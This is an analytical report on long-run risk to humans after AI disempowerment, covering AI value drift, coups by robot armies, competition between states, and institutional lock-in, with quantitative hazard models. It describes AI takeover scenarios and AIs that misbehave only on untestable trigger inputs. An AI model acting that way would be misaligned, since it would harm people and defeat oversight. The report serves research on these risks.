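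*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* bases its optimism on the falling share. People tend to drive species extinct when preserving them takes a lot of resources, and they mistreat animals when they can get something from them, as in factory farms. Technologically mature AIs would have no use for humans, and so no motive to exploit them. The post relies on AIs having a slight concern for humans, comparable to what people might feel for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

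The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. In the online discussion of the post, a critic borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that a similar fraction of a billionaire's fortune is a couple of dollars, yet you can't get a billionaire to give you that. Other commenters answer that people do spend money on endangered species and historical relics, and that humanity as a whole would be a much more conspicuous cause than one stranger.

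Another critic calls the arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium", arguing that AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power with them. This seems wrong if protecting humans costs very little. Suppose it costs a billionth of the AIs' wealth, and real power-sharing would begin at around 1 percent. AIs willing to spend anything between those amounts would leave humans alive and powerless, and the upper amount is ten million times the lower one.

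The post places most of the remaining extinction risk in a transitional period, before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage. While they are confined to Earth, the planet makes up nearly all their resources, and one commenter suggests that an impatient superintelligence might turn the biosphere into computing hardware. A respondent answers that it could scan everybody first, or rebuild humanity later from genetic data and archives, but admits that with rebuilding, everyone then alive would still die. Rebuilding would therefore not protect people in the sense of securing their survival.

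After the transition, the hazard might fall fast enough for protection to last. If AIs spread through space at a constant speed, the volume they reach grows with the cube of time. If the hazard is proportional to the share of resources needed to care for humans, it then falls as 1/t³, and the cumulative hazard is finite. That proportionality is a guess, and the expansion can't continue forever. According to the post, the reachable universe contains about four billion galaxies, and resources should run down in the very distant future, which could make care take up a larger share of them again.

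The hazard rate is not constant on either account. If caring for humans takes few resources, surviving the first few centuries would be a reason to expect humans to stay safe afterwards. On Duvenaud's account it would be almost no evidence of later safety, because he expects those centuries to be comfortable anyway.

### Competition between states and firms

Competition might remove protection that everyone would prefer to keep, but the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe mainly threatens human power, which humans have already lost under premise 1. Once machines make all the decisions, looking after people no longer slows those decisions down, so the only competitive disadvantage left is the resources their upkeep takes.

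The upkeep of people affects a state's ability to compete a great deal if it lowers the state's growth rate, and very little if it is a one-off cost. If two states start out equal, and one grows by 2 percent a year because it looks after people while its rival grows by 3 percent, the rival will be about 2.6 times as large after a century and about 17,000 times as large after a thousand years. If the first state instead gives up 1 percent of its initial wealth once and then grows as fast as its rival, it stays about four months behind forever. A fixed reserve of land is closer to the one-off cost, at least until land starts to limit growth.

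Population growth would turn a small fixed cost of supporting humans into a large one. At 1 percent growth a year, the population would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years. Duvenaud accepts that unlimited reproduction would be unstable if everyone received a public income. Somebody would have to limit births or decide which new people, copies or uploads qualify for support, and a powerless population might have no say in those rules.

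Governments may also stop needing people long before they stop supporting them financially. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares states funded by taxes on AI with states funded by oil, and argues that both lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is badly overstated for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Duvenaud instead uses Saudi Arabia as an example of a class of princes' relatives who have comfortable make-work jobs but very little political freedom. Oil states therefore show that rulers who don't depend on their subjects' work can treat them well or badly, which makes these states better evidence about the loss of influence than about the loss of protection.

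Redistribution can increase the dependence it is meant to reduce. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a government distributes AI wealth, its citizens need payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. The hazard from this dependence would rise as the government needed people less, then level off once it needed nothing from them.

Some dangers could ease once people had no influence left. Duvenaud expects unemployed citizens to become full-time activists, because lobbying for a bigger public income would be their only way to get richer. Governments might crack down because the activism worked. People who can't organise or vote are easier to harm, but they pose no threat, so a government has much less reason to crack down on them. They may still own something worth taking, so scarcity would remain dangerous even after political conflict had ended.

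When Wiblin asked for a probability, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. A constant hazard of about 1.8 percent a year would produce the midpoint of that range. This figure does not measure the hazard facing humans who are already powerless. His estimate covers sudden AI takeovers as well as the gradual process, and he expects a sudden takeover, or a failure to align AI, to interrupt the gradual process in the most likely future. By "doom" he also means the destruction of almost everything he values, an outcome that people could survive.

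Most of that pessimism is about competition. He puts the chance of a stable dominant power that mostly gets values wrong at only 5 to 10 percent. He expects the capacity for global coordination to improve while human influence declines, so it matters which happens first. If AIs settle their rivalry while people still have influence, people may get a place in the settlement. If rivals instead stay evenly matched and keep fighting over territory, the hazard would be closer to the constant one in premise 3, because each contest would carry some chance that the winner takes the humans' land.

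### Drift in the protectors' values

AIs that look after humans today might have successors that don't want to. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now, an ideology that ruined its human followers tended to die out with them, or to decline when their community did. One held by AIs would face no such limit, and might spread faster because AIs can produce and test ideas quickly. Duvenaud imagines a society that condemns special protection for humans as "speciesist" and perhaps even outlaws arguing for it.

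A simple model shows how drift in AIs' willingness to spend on humans interacts with the cost of care. Suppose AIs will spend up to some tiny share of their wealth on humans, and protection fails the first time this limit drops below the cost. The limit starts at ten times the cost, then rises or falls by about 10 percent in a typical year, with no overall trend. The table shows the chance that protection lasts without a break, for different trends in the cost of care as a share of the AIs' wealth.

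| Yearly trend in the relative cost of care | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | 86% | 0.2% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Stays the same | 98% | 53% | 18% | 0 |
| Falls by 0.1% | 98% | 64% | 40% | 37% |
| Falls by 1% | 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

If willingness to pay for protection starts at R times the cost, the cost falls at a yearly rate g, and willingness changes randomly by a proportion s in a typical year, the chance that protection ever fails is R^(−2g/s²). With R = 10, g = 0.01 and s = 0.1, that chance is 10⁻², or 1 percent.

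Drift can therefore produce very different hazards. If the cost of care rises by 1 percent a year, protection lasts 230 years on average, and the hazard approaches a constant 0.5 percent a year. If the cost has no trend, the hazard eventually falls as roughly 1/(2t), which is too slow to prevent eventual loss, as in the model of wandering goodwill that Ord described. If the cost keeps falling, the total hazard is finite. Premise 3 is true only in the first row, which combines scarcity with drift.

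The model treats willingness and cost as independent, which is probably too optimistic. When something becomes valuable, people often find moral reasons why its owners don't deserve it. In Duvenaud's example of a household living on an acre, the neighbours start to disapprove only when the land could support millions of other minds. If AIs reason in the same way, rising costs would also reduce willingness.

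A founding document that each generation of AIs trains on, or some similar force, might keep pulling values back towards a fixed level. That would stop values from drifting without limit, but if the margin between that level and the point where protection fails is fixed, the hazard would still be constant. Suppose each generation's concern for humans varies independently around the same average, following a normal distribution. If protection fails at three standard deviations below the average, the chance of failure is about 1 in 740 per generation, and protection has a 26 percent chance of lasting a thousand generations. If it fails only at five standard deviations below, the chance of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million per generation, and protection has a 99.97 percent chance of lasting that long. Premise 3 holds in both cases, but in the second it would take millions of generations to matter.

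*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* avoids this problem only on the condition that AIs keep their own values from drifting. Without that condition, the small amount of resources needed to protect people does not by itself keep them safe, because someone still has to want to use those resources to protect them.

### Human owners and shared laws

If humans own the AIs, the profits go to humans, and it is hard to see how they end up poor. If AIs remain honest with their owners and have no property rights, and the great powers avoid all-out war, shareholders could spend the profits as they liked. They would notice if their companies stopped paying them, and they could replace the AIs responsible. Power would probably become concentrated among some humans. This is an objection to premise 1, but it applies only to the owners. Everyone else could still be powerless and depend on other people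 for protection.

Duvenaud doubts that human ownership would last. He pointed out in 2025 that ordinary people could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI because both companies were private, so most people were already missing out on one of the largest creations of wealth in history. He also thinks a society could not stably deny property or legal standing to its most productive and persuasive beings. Once some AIs could own things, they might earn higher returns than humans and gradually own more of the economy.

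His historical examples are better evidence that groups lose power than that they lose protection. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer. English kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. But the kings kept their palaces, and the aristocrats remained rich by most people's standards. Both groups lived comfortably for generations on what was left of their old position, though in a country that still depended on human beings.

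In response to the objection that corporations run by AIs would hasten disempowerment, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could redistribute the gains through taxes. Taxes might also distort AIs' behaviour less than people's, since AIs may have no clear sense of leisure to choose over work. This reply also denies premise 1. If people can still change the rules by voting, they also have a way to recover power, which Sienicki and Sienicki would count as a reason not to call its loss permanent.

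*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how voting might stop giving people power. Each time officials let an AI system decide without them, their institutions get worse at judging such decisions. Eventually people still have voting rights and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest what the AI systems do. Voters would find out whether their votes still gave them power only when they tried to overrule those systems.

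Property law might also protect humans who could not enforce it, because stronger parties rely on it. AIs that trade with one another need secure property and enforceable contracts. An AI that helped take the weakest owners' property would have to consider whether its own might be taken next. This is a reason to expect a low hazard rate but not a declining one, so it does not answer premise 3 by itself.

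However, lawmakers can single out one group. Vichy took citizenship from Algeria's Jews without cancelling that of other French citizens. Humans and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart, and the AIs could agree to divide human property among themselves so that all of them gained. The law would protect people best while human and AI property were hard to separate, for instance because people and AIs held shares in the same companies. If human holdings shrank to a few reserves and a public income, taking them would not endanger anyone else's property, and the hazard would rise.

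### Changes of regime

Protection can also end because someone new takes charge. Duvenaud argues that automation would make coups easier. Today a plotter has to persuade many officers and soldiers, and if someone claims on the radio to be the new president, people can phone soldiers they know to check. With a robot army, a few people with administrator access might be able to carry out a coup. Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was in control, and people would be too weak to reverse the coup.

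The hazard from regime change is the yearly rate at which regimes change multiplied by the chance that a new one withdraws protection. If a new regime arrives every 50 years and one in twenty withdraws protection, the hazard averages 0.1 percent a year, and protection has a 36 percent chance of surviving the 20 changes in a thousand years. This hazard most resembles the constant one in the long-run argument, provided that later regimes are as likely as earlier ones to withdraw protection.

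The risk that a regime withdraws protection could easily rise or fall from one regime to the next. If it starts at 5 percent and grows by a tenth with each new regime, perhaps because each has weaker ties to humans, protection has a 4 percent chance of surviving 20 changes. If it instead halves each time, perhaps because every new regime inherits institutions that have already survived a handover, protection has about a 90 percent chance of surviving any number of changes. Regime changes could also become less frequent, especially if one regime deliberately made itself permanent.

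### Disempowerment spirals

People usually lose power by degrees, and how much they have left affects how likely they are to lose more. *Disempowerment spirals*, by Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt, defines such a spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's capacity to respond to that same threat. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it. A criminal organisation takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, which makes the next crime harder to stop.

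A group can lose its ability to understand a threat, to act on it, or to work together. This usually makes the group more vulnerable to other threats too. People with HIV often die of infections that a healthy body would fight off, and similarly, humans too divided to resist a land tax would probably also struggle to resist a coup.

Suppose humans lose a fifth of their remaining power in each setback, and the yearly risk of another setback is inversely proportional to the power they have left. If the risk starts at 1 percent, the average wait is 100 years for the first setback, 80 for the second, 64 for the third, and so on. Humans lose roughly half of their original power in about 244 years on average, and practically all the rest in only another 256. The tenth setback comes after about 446 years on average, compared with 1,000 years under a constant 1 percent risk.

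Douglas and Cotton-Barratt say that the point of no return typically comes well before power runs out. People may still have considerable power when containing the threat begins to require more than they have. This helps to explain why a society might fail to stop a process it can see going wrong. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit that some spirals leave the victim weakened but alive, and that they have no tight argument that most existential risks work this way.

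A spiral raises the hazard only while humans still have power to lose. The long-run argument begins when they have none, and from then on the risk depends on their protectors. Spirals therefore support premise 1 much more than premise 3. They could matter again if the protectors were in one themselves, for instance if friendly AIs lost territory to hostile ones and became less able to defend the rest.

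To support his objection about missing resistance, Jedlička cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and recent strikes by screenwriters over the use of AI. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so people might lose power in one place while keeping it in another. That is a good objection to assuming that premise 1 would come true everywhere at once. The Luddites are weaker evidence, since they show that people resist without showing that resistance succeeds, and Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

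He also concedes that the gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order. For humans who already depended on others' goodwill, a failed uprising could be worse than none. The argument that AIs could care for humans using few resources assumes that humans are safe to keep, and a revolt would give AIs a reason to doubt that.

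## Whether lock-in can bring the risk close to zero

Coups, drifting values and competition for land endanger powerless people as long as the world keeps changing in ways that nobody controls. If a political order became almost permanent, and protecting humans was one of its fixed aims, the yearly risk might fall so low that premise 3 would be false, or true only with a minimum risk too low to matter for millions of years.

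*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that such an order is possible. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and claims that extreme stability would be feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on informal notes by Riedel in arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

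### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if people had good reason to be uncertain about it before then and much less reason afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a real chance. Human extinction is one example. They worry most about the values of powerful actors, and count values as locked in even if the lock-in ends after millions of years.

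They chose not to use the definition in Ord's book *The Precipice*, which requires that key aspects of the future be almost impossible to change. Whether a change is possible depends on who might make it, and it is hard to say whether a being designed not to want the change could make it. An AI that looks after humans might be able to stop but almost certain never to do so, and their definition would count this as lock-in. Their definition also fits the hazard rate better, because a hazard rate measures how likely a loss is, not how difficult it would be to bring about.

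The definition doesn't require the outcome to be good. This report uses *protective lock-in* for the lock-in of an order that protects humans, and *hostile lock-in* for the lock-in of one that doesn't, whether it is meant to harm people or merely has no use for them.

### How an institution could keep its goals

To keep its goals for a million years, an institution has to preserve them in detail. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. With AGI, the institution could store a whole mind, such as a copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. It could then start up that mind and consult it whenever a new dilemma arose.

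Computers can keep such a mind intact by storing several copies of every bit and using the majority value. If each of five copies of a bit has an independent one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, the chance that the majority flips is about one in 100 million. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the same method works for calculations and needs only a modest amount of extra hardware, since the amount per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

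Majority voting doesn't help if a meteor hits the computer, so the institution also needs copies in distant places and must replace any lost copy within a day, as with Eubanks's hard drives. If each of four copies has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being destroyed each day, the chance of losing all four on the same day at some point in a million years is about 0.04 percent.

Perfect storage and flawless hardware don't stop an AI's goals from changing. AIs that act in the world have to learn, and if their goals are mixed up with the rest of their thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could shift those goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting AIs to a state that the institution has tested. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them debate the decision.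 AIs that need long experience for their work could have supervisors with less exposure to whatever might corrupt them.

Testing could miss an AI that plans to misbehave only when it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The report suggests close supervision whenever such an input appears, along with tools for reading an AI's internal reasoning. A very cautious institution could go further and forbid ideas that unsettle its AIs, or halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

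The institution must also stop anybody else from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider one with uncontested military and economic power, whose loyal AIs do all the essential work, so strikes and mutinies would be no threat. It would have the resources for an AI to watch every person, but they think it could probably manage with much less, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for parts of space it did not control. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage in a very centralised world.

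"AGI and Lock-in" treats its arguments about storage and about preventing disruption as solid. It is somewhat less certain that an institution could create AIs that share its goals and go on sharing them. The paper finds no credible objection to total stability, but it also has no argument that rules out every source of drift. It is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by accepting complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, the paper judges that a society stable for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

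Those probabilities concern whether stability can be achieved, not whether anyone will achieve it, let alone whether humans would be safe under it.

### Why the old causes of collapse might disappear

Past regimes give little reason to expect permanence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of instability depend on conditions that AGI could remove.

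Foreign powers bring down many states, but a world government would have no foreign rivals. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) described a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. Their system lasts only if reliable successors take over, but while freer countries exist, the rulers must either expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall behind those countries. He concluded that the great dangers were technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards world government. AIs that never age would solve the succession problem for a ruler, and global dominance would remove the rivals.

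How much leaders' deaths matter is uncertain. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, longer lives alone would add little stability, and lock-in would depend mostly on loyal AI forces and the absence of rivals.

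New technology has also changed what people value. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would end once people or AIs had invented every major technology. It might end earlier if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention could let a rival catch up.

Finally, rebellions tend to succeed when soldiers join them or stand aside, and automated forces would do neither. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of this check on power among the main dangers of disempowerment. The same loss would help a protective order survive, though it would help a hostile order just as much.

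### Stability in stages

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant actor could build a million-year institution in stages, first securing enough stability for a few decades, then using those decades to extend it to a few centuries, and continuing from there. The founders would not need to commit all the resources, possess all the technology or settle all their values at the beginning.

William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity" in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to keep power for 10 years. During that time they make it very likely that they will last another 20, and then another 40. The point of no return could come before anyone has the tools to make their power permanent, as Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* also argues.

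However, "very probably" surviving each stage is not enough to make the order permanent. If each stage is twice as long as the last and has a 5 percent chance of failure, the order has about a 42 percent chance of surviving the 17 stages it takes to pass a million years. But it is certain to fail eventually, as is protection that faces the same risk at every handover between generations of AIs. Leaders who want permanence must make each stage safer as a whole than the shorter one before it.

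### A race between lock-in and loss

In the long-run argument, a small yearly chance of disaster compounds over time. Finnveden and colleagues apply the same reasoning to stability. If society has a small, fixed probability of entering a stable state each year, it should eventually enter one. They also address the possibility that this probability shrinks. If many stable states are reasonably likely today but all of them later become permanently very unlikely, they argue, then something is keeping society out of them, so at least some minimal stabilisation has already happened.

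Loss of protection and lock-in are competing risks, so the outcome depends on which comes first. In an illustrative case, humans are protected now, and each year brings a 0.2 percent chance of losing that protection, a 0.3 percent chance of protective lock-in and a 0.1 percent chance of hostile lock-in. The rates add up to 0.6 percent, so the first of these events happens after 167 years on average. Protective lock-in accounts for half of the total rate, so it comes first half the time. Loss comes first a third of the time, but if lock-in were impossible, the same constant hazard would eventually make loss certain.

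| Change to the example | Protective lock-in first | Hostile lock-in first | Loss first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% | 33% | 167 years |
| Loss half as likely per year | 60% | 20% | 20% | 200 years |
| Both kinds of lock-in twice as likely | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100 years |
| Protective lock-in a tenth as likely | 9% | 30% | 61% | 303 years |

Halving the hazard improves the odds that protective lock-in comes first exactly as much as doubling the speed of lock-in. But if protective lock-in is only three times as likely as hostile lock-in, its chance of coming first can't exceed 75 percent, however fast lock-in arrives. Raising that limit requires making protective lock-in more likely relative to hostile lock-in.

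The possibility of recovery helps a little. Suppose people who have lost protection have a 0.4 percent yearly chance of regaining it, and the order that mistreats them has a 0.4 percent yearly chance of becoming locked in. Half of the losses then end in recovery, and the chance of eventually reaching protective lock-in rises from 50 to 60 percent. The other half become permanent through lock-in, so Premise 4, which is doubtful for most losses short of extinction, would be true of them.

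Even protective lock-in may leave some risk. If the hazard afterwards stays at one in a million per year, protection has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years beyond the lock-in. Since protective lock-in comes first only half the time, the overall chance is about 18 percent. If the hazard is instead one in a billion per year, the overall chance is close to 50 percent. As long as a constant hazard remains, the conclusion of the long-run argument still holds, though lock-in may postpone it by an enormous time.

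One in a million per year is also roughly the natural risk that humans face now. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 existential risk from natural disasters this century. They argue that an AI civilisation would be much safer, because it could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano blocked the sun, and germs can't infect computers. Humans would still need crops and could still fall ill. An institution could survive such a disaster with its values intact while the people in its care starved, unless it had stored food for them or deflected the asteroid. Better technology should make these precautions easier, but the institution would have to use it for the benefit of humans.

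Nobody has good estimates of the rates of protective and hostile lock-in. MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In the simplest case, this would mean a one in three chance that the value of the future is completely settled this century, with nothing settled otherwise. Spread over 75 years, that chance is about 0.5 percent a year, close to the combined lock-in rate of 0.4 percent in the example. But this figure does not separate protective from hostile lock-in, and the odds of lasting protection depend heavily on that split.

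### Whether anyone would gain enough power

Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Such an agreement may never happen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won the fights over territory.

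Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each has an even chance of holding when the ones before it fail, the probability that none holds is 12.5 percent, though Assadi does not argue for any particular figure. Competition could also end in a lock-in that nobody planned. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that had won by then might stay dominant indefinitely, and they would include care for humans only if that care was not a competitive handicap.

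MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one country or alliance will become dominant, because accelerating growth could turn a small lead in AI into a decisive one. Forethought's later note *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes the possibility that bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. Hanson has long doubted that a single AI could suddenly leap ahead of everyone else, a scenario known as "foom". In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he reviews MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* and objects that foom is the only scenario in the book that seems remotely able to produce a permanent takeover.

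The Forethought essay partly answers this by describing lock-in without a single ruler. Two countries could sign a treaty and build armies of AIs loyal to it, provided each could inspect the other's AIs. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that everyone keeps what they have. If star systems are easy to defend, the groups that first claim them might hold them forever. MacAskill grants that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but he thinks advanced technology might make it last.

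A lasting advantage for defenders would benefit powerless people only if they started out under a good protector. Algeria's Jews regained their citizenship because Allied armies could land in North Africa. If no army could ever invade, people whose protector turned on them could not be rescued from outside, and the recovery rate for such losses would be close to zero.

### Whether the goals would include protecting humans

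The techniques for preserving goals work for almost any goal. Finnveden and colleagues give the examples of making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, revering a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted. An institution could ban weapons or revere a god for a million years without ensuring that anyone has food.

As with a settlement between rival AIs, people can bargain for a place in a locked-in order only if they still have power when it forms. The long-run argument assumes that humans are powerless, so their place would depend on what the AIs or the few remaining human rulers wanted when the order formed. *AGI and Lock-in* deliberately leaves out whether stable institutions would be possible after AIs with the wrong goals took over. Such AIs could use error correction and backups as well as anyone. It is harder to say whether they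 could keep their successors loyal to goals that nobody designed.

Human rulers might be no better. MacAskill warns that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator might torture enemies for entertainment. A ruler who could design citizens to approve of the regime might not even need to oppress them. Hostile lock-in could be worse than extinction for the humans under such a ruler.

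A political order can fail humans even if it isn't designed to harm them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, but that "futarchy" might. In this system, which he proposed, voters choose measurable goals and betting markets determine which policies are expected to achieve them and should be adopted. A futarchy whose goals were to last as long as possible and please its residents might suppress every rival and let the population dwindle to extinction, even though each resident had a pleasant life.

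A promise to protect humans also needs a definition of "human". Finnveden and colleagues note that goals depend on concepts and may become unpredictable if the meanings of those concepts shift. After centuries of genetic change and mind copying, a narrow definition might exclude most people's descendants. Under a broad one, the institution might consider its promise kept even if it shut off the food supply, as long as it stored a few digital copies.

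### Hanson's case that nothing stays the same

Hanson's main objection to value lock-in is that immortality doesn't produce stable values or a takeover. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it changes and decays. He sees good reasons to doubt that an AI would keep its values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched. He also finds it easy to imagine a world full of competing immortals, with none taking over. Even a power that ruled Earth would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years, so he does not expect lock-in to last forever. Finnveden and colleagues largely agree about the aliens, but this does not affect their claim about the next few million years.

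*Will World Government Rot?*, also on Overcoming Bias, describes how the decay happens. Programmers change software to meet new needs, and each change tends to tangle parts that used to be separate. This makes the next change harder, and in the end the owners usually have the program rewritten from scratch. Legal systems become tangled too, which is why the emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified. Old firms are no more likely to fail than young ones, but they grow more slowly. Other firms or empires can replace one that decays, but a world government would have no others to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

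Resetting AIs to an earlier state would remove the tangled changes in the AIs themselves, but not those in the factories, supply chains and rules around them, which a freshly reset AI would have to relearn. The institution could avoid this problem by freezing everything, which is the stagnation that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind for stability on Earth. They put the natural limit on that stability at one to two billion years, when the changing sun will kill off complex life. Freezing technology would also leave the institution less able to deal with unforeseen dangers.

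Hanson's examples mostly come from systems whose owners needed them to change, so they are weaker evidence about an institution willing to sacrifice almost anything to stay the same. They still give a reason to expect that staying the same would require large sacrifices, and to doubt that an order that also pursued growth and new knowledge could make its hazard rate very low. If Hanson is right, hostile orders would decay too, which gives some hope to people living under one.

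Errors that the AIs share may be harder to remove than rot. If nine copies of an AI vote on a dilemma and each has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging it, the majority will be wrong about once in 30,000 cases. But if all nine share a weakness that makes them misjudge one dilemma in a thousand, the majority will be wrong at about that rate, and a reset won't help because the original has the same weakness. If such a vote decided the fate of humans once a century, the hazard would be about one in 100,000 a year, ten times the floor in the earlier example. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution avoid troublesome dilemmas or choose a safe option, but it can only do that for dilemmas it recognises as troublesome.

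### Who could correct a mistake

Founders who lock in protection may get something wrong, such as the definition of a human or how much land people need. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. An institution strong enough to prevent revolutions could still let its population change it by voting. But this design denies premise 1 and does not help people who are already powerless.

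Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, doubts that all influence over future minds must come early and then vanish. There might instead be a long period of reacting to those minds' behaviour and rewarding it when it is good. This argument has some force against the prediction that AIs will inevitably turn on humans, which is his target. But humans without resources would have nothing to offer as a reward, so somebody else would have to notice their situation and care about it.

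One compromise is to let commitments expire. Forethought includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among its ways of keeping options open. Regular reviews would let the protectors repair mistakes, but would also let them drop the protection. Suppose a permanent order has a 20 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw that nobody can fix later. Another order holds a review every century. Each review catches any such flaw in time but has a 1 percent chance of ending protection. The reviewed order is safer for about the first 2,200 years, after which the permanent order is safer unless the reviews become less dangerous.

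Someone must also keep the options open between reviews, and Hanson considers that dangerous in itself. MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out its values before doing anything irreversible. In his review of the book, Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to hold back competition for that long could lock in its own values instead. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a world government that faced no outside threats could more easily preserve itself even if it did harm. Humans who had already lost their power could not make such a government keep to its timetable.

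## The parallel with the time-of-perils debate about existential risk

An older debate, about the survival of humanity as a whole, also depends on whether risk has a lower limit. The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a lasting low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations go through such a period, when they gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it.

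David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this hypothesis matters a great deal. Many people who work to prevent human extinction believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because so many future lives depend on it. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad replies that if the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably has a short future, so there is much less to gain by protecting it.

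### What a constant risk does to the value of the future

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

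If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, which comes to v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect to survive for less time afterwards. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

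Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2 percent, but only 0.05v if it is 20 percent. Assuming that the value of life grows over time raises the value of cutting risk, but far more for optimists. If the Nth century from now is N² times as valuable as this one, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20 percent and 49,950v at 0.2 percent.

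### How low and how lasting the later risk must be

Thorstad then adds a time of perils to the model. The risk is r for N centuries and a lower level q ever after. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is never more than v. In the second, fr(1 − r)^(N−1) is the extra chance of reaching safety, and v(1 − q)/q is the value of safety. The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut in risk when the risk in each dangerous century is 20 percent. The bottom row extends Thorstad's figures with the same formula.

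| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |
| One in a million | 16,000v | 2,700v | 290v | 0.5v |

(A passage in the paper's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

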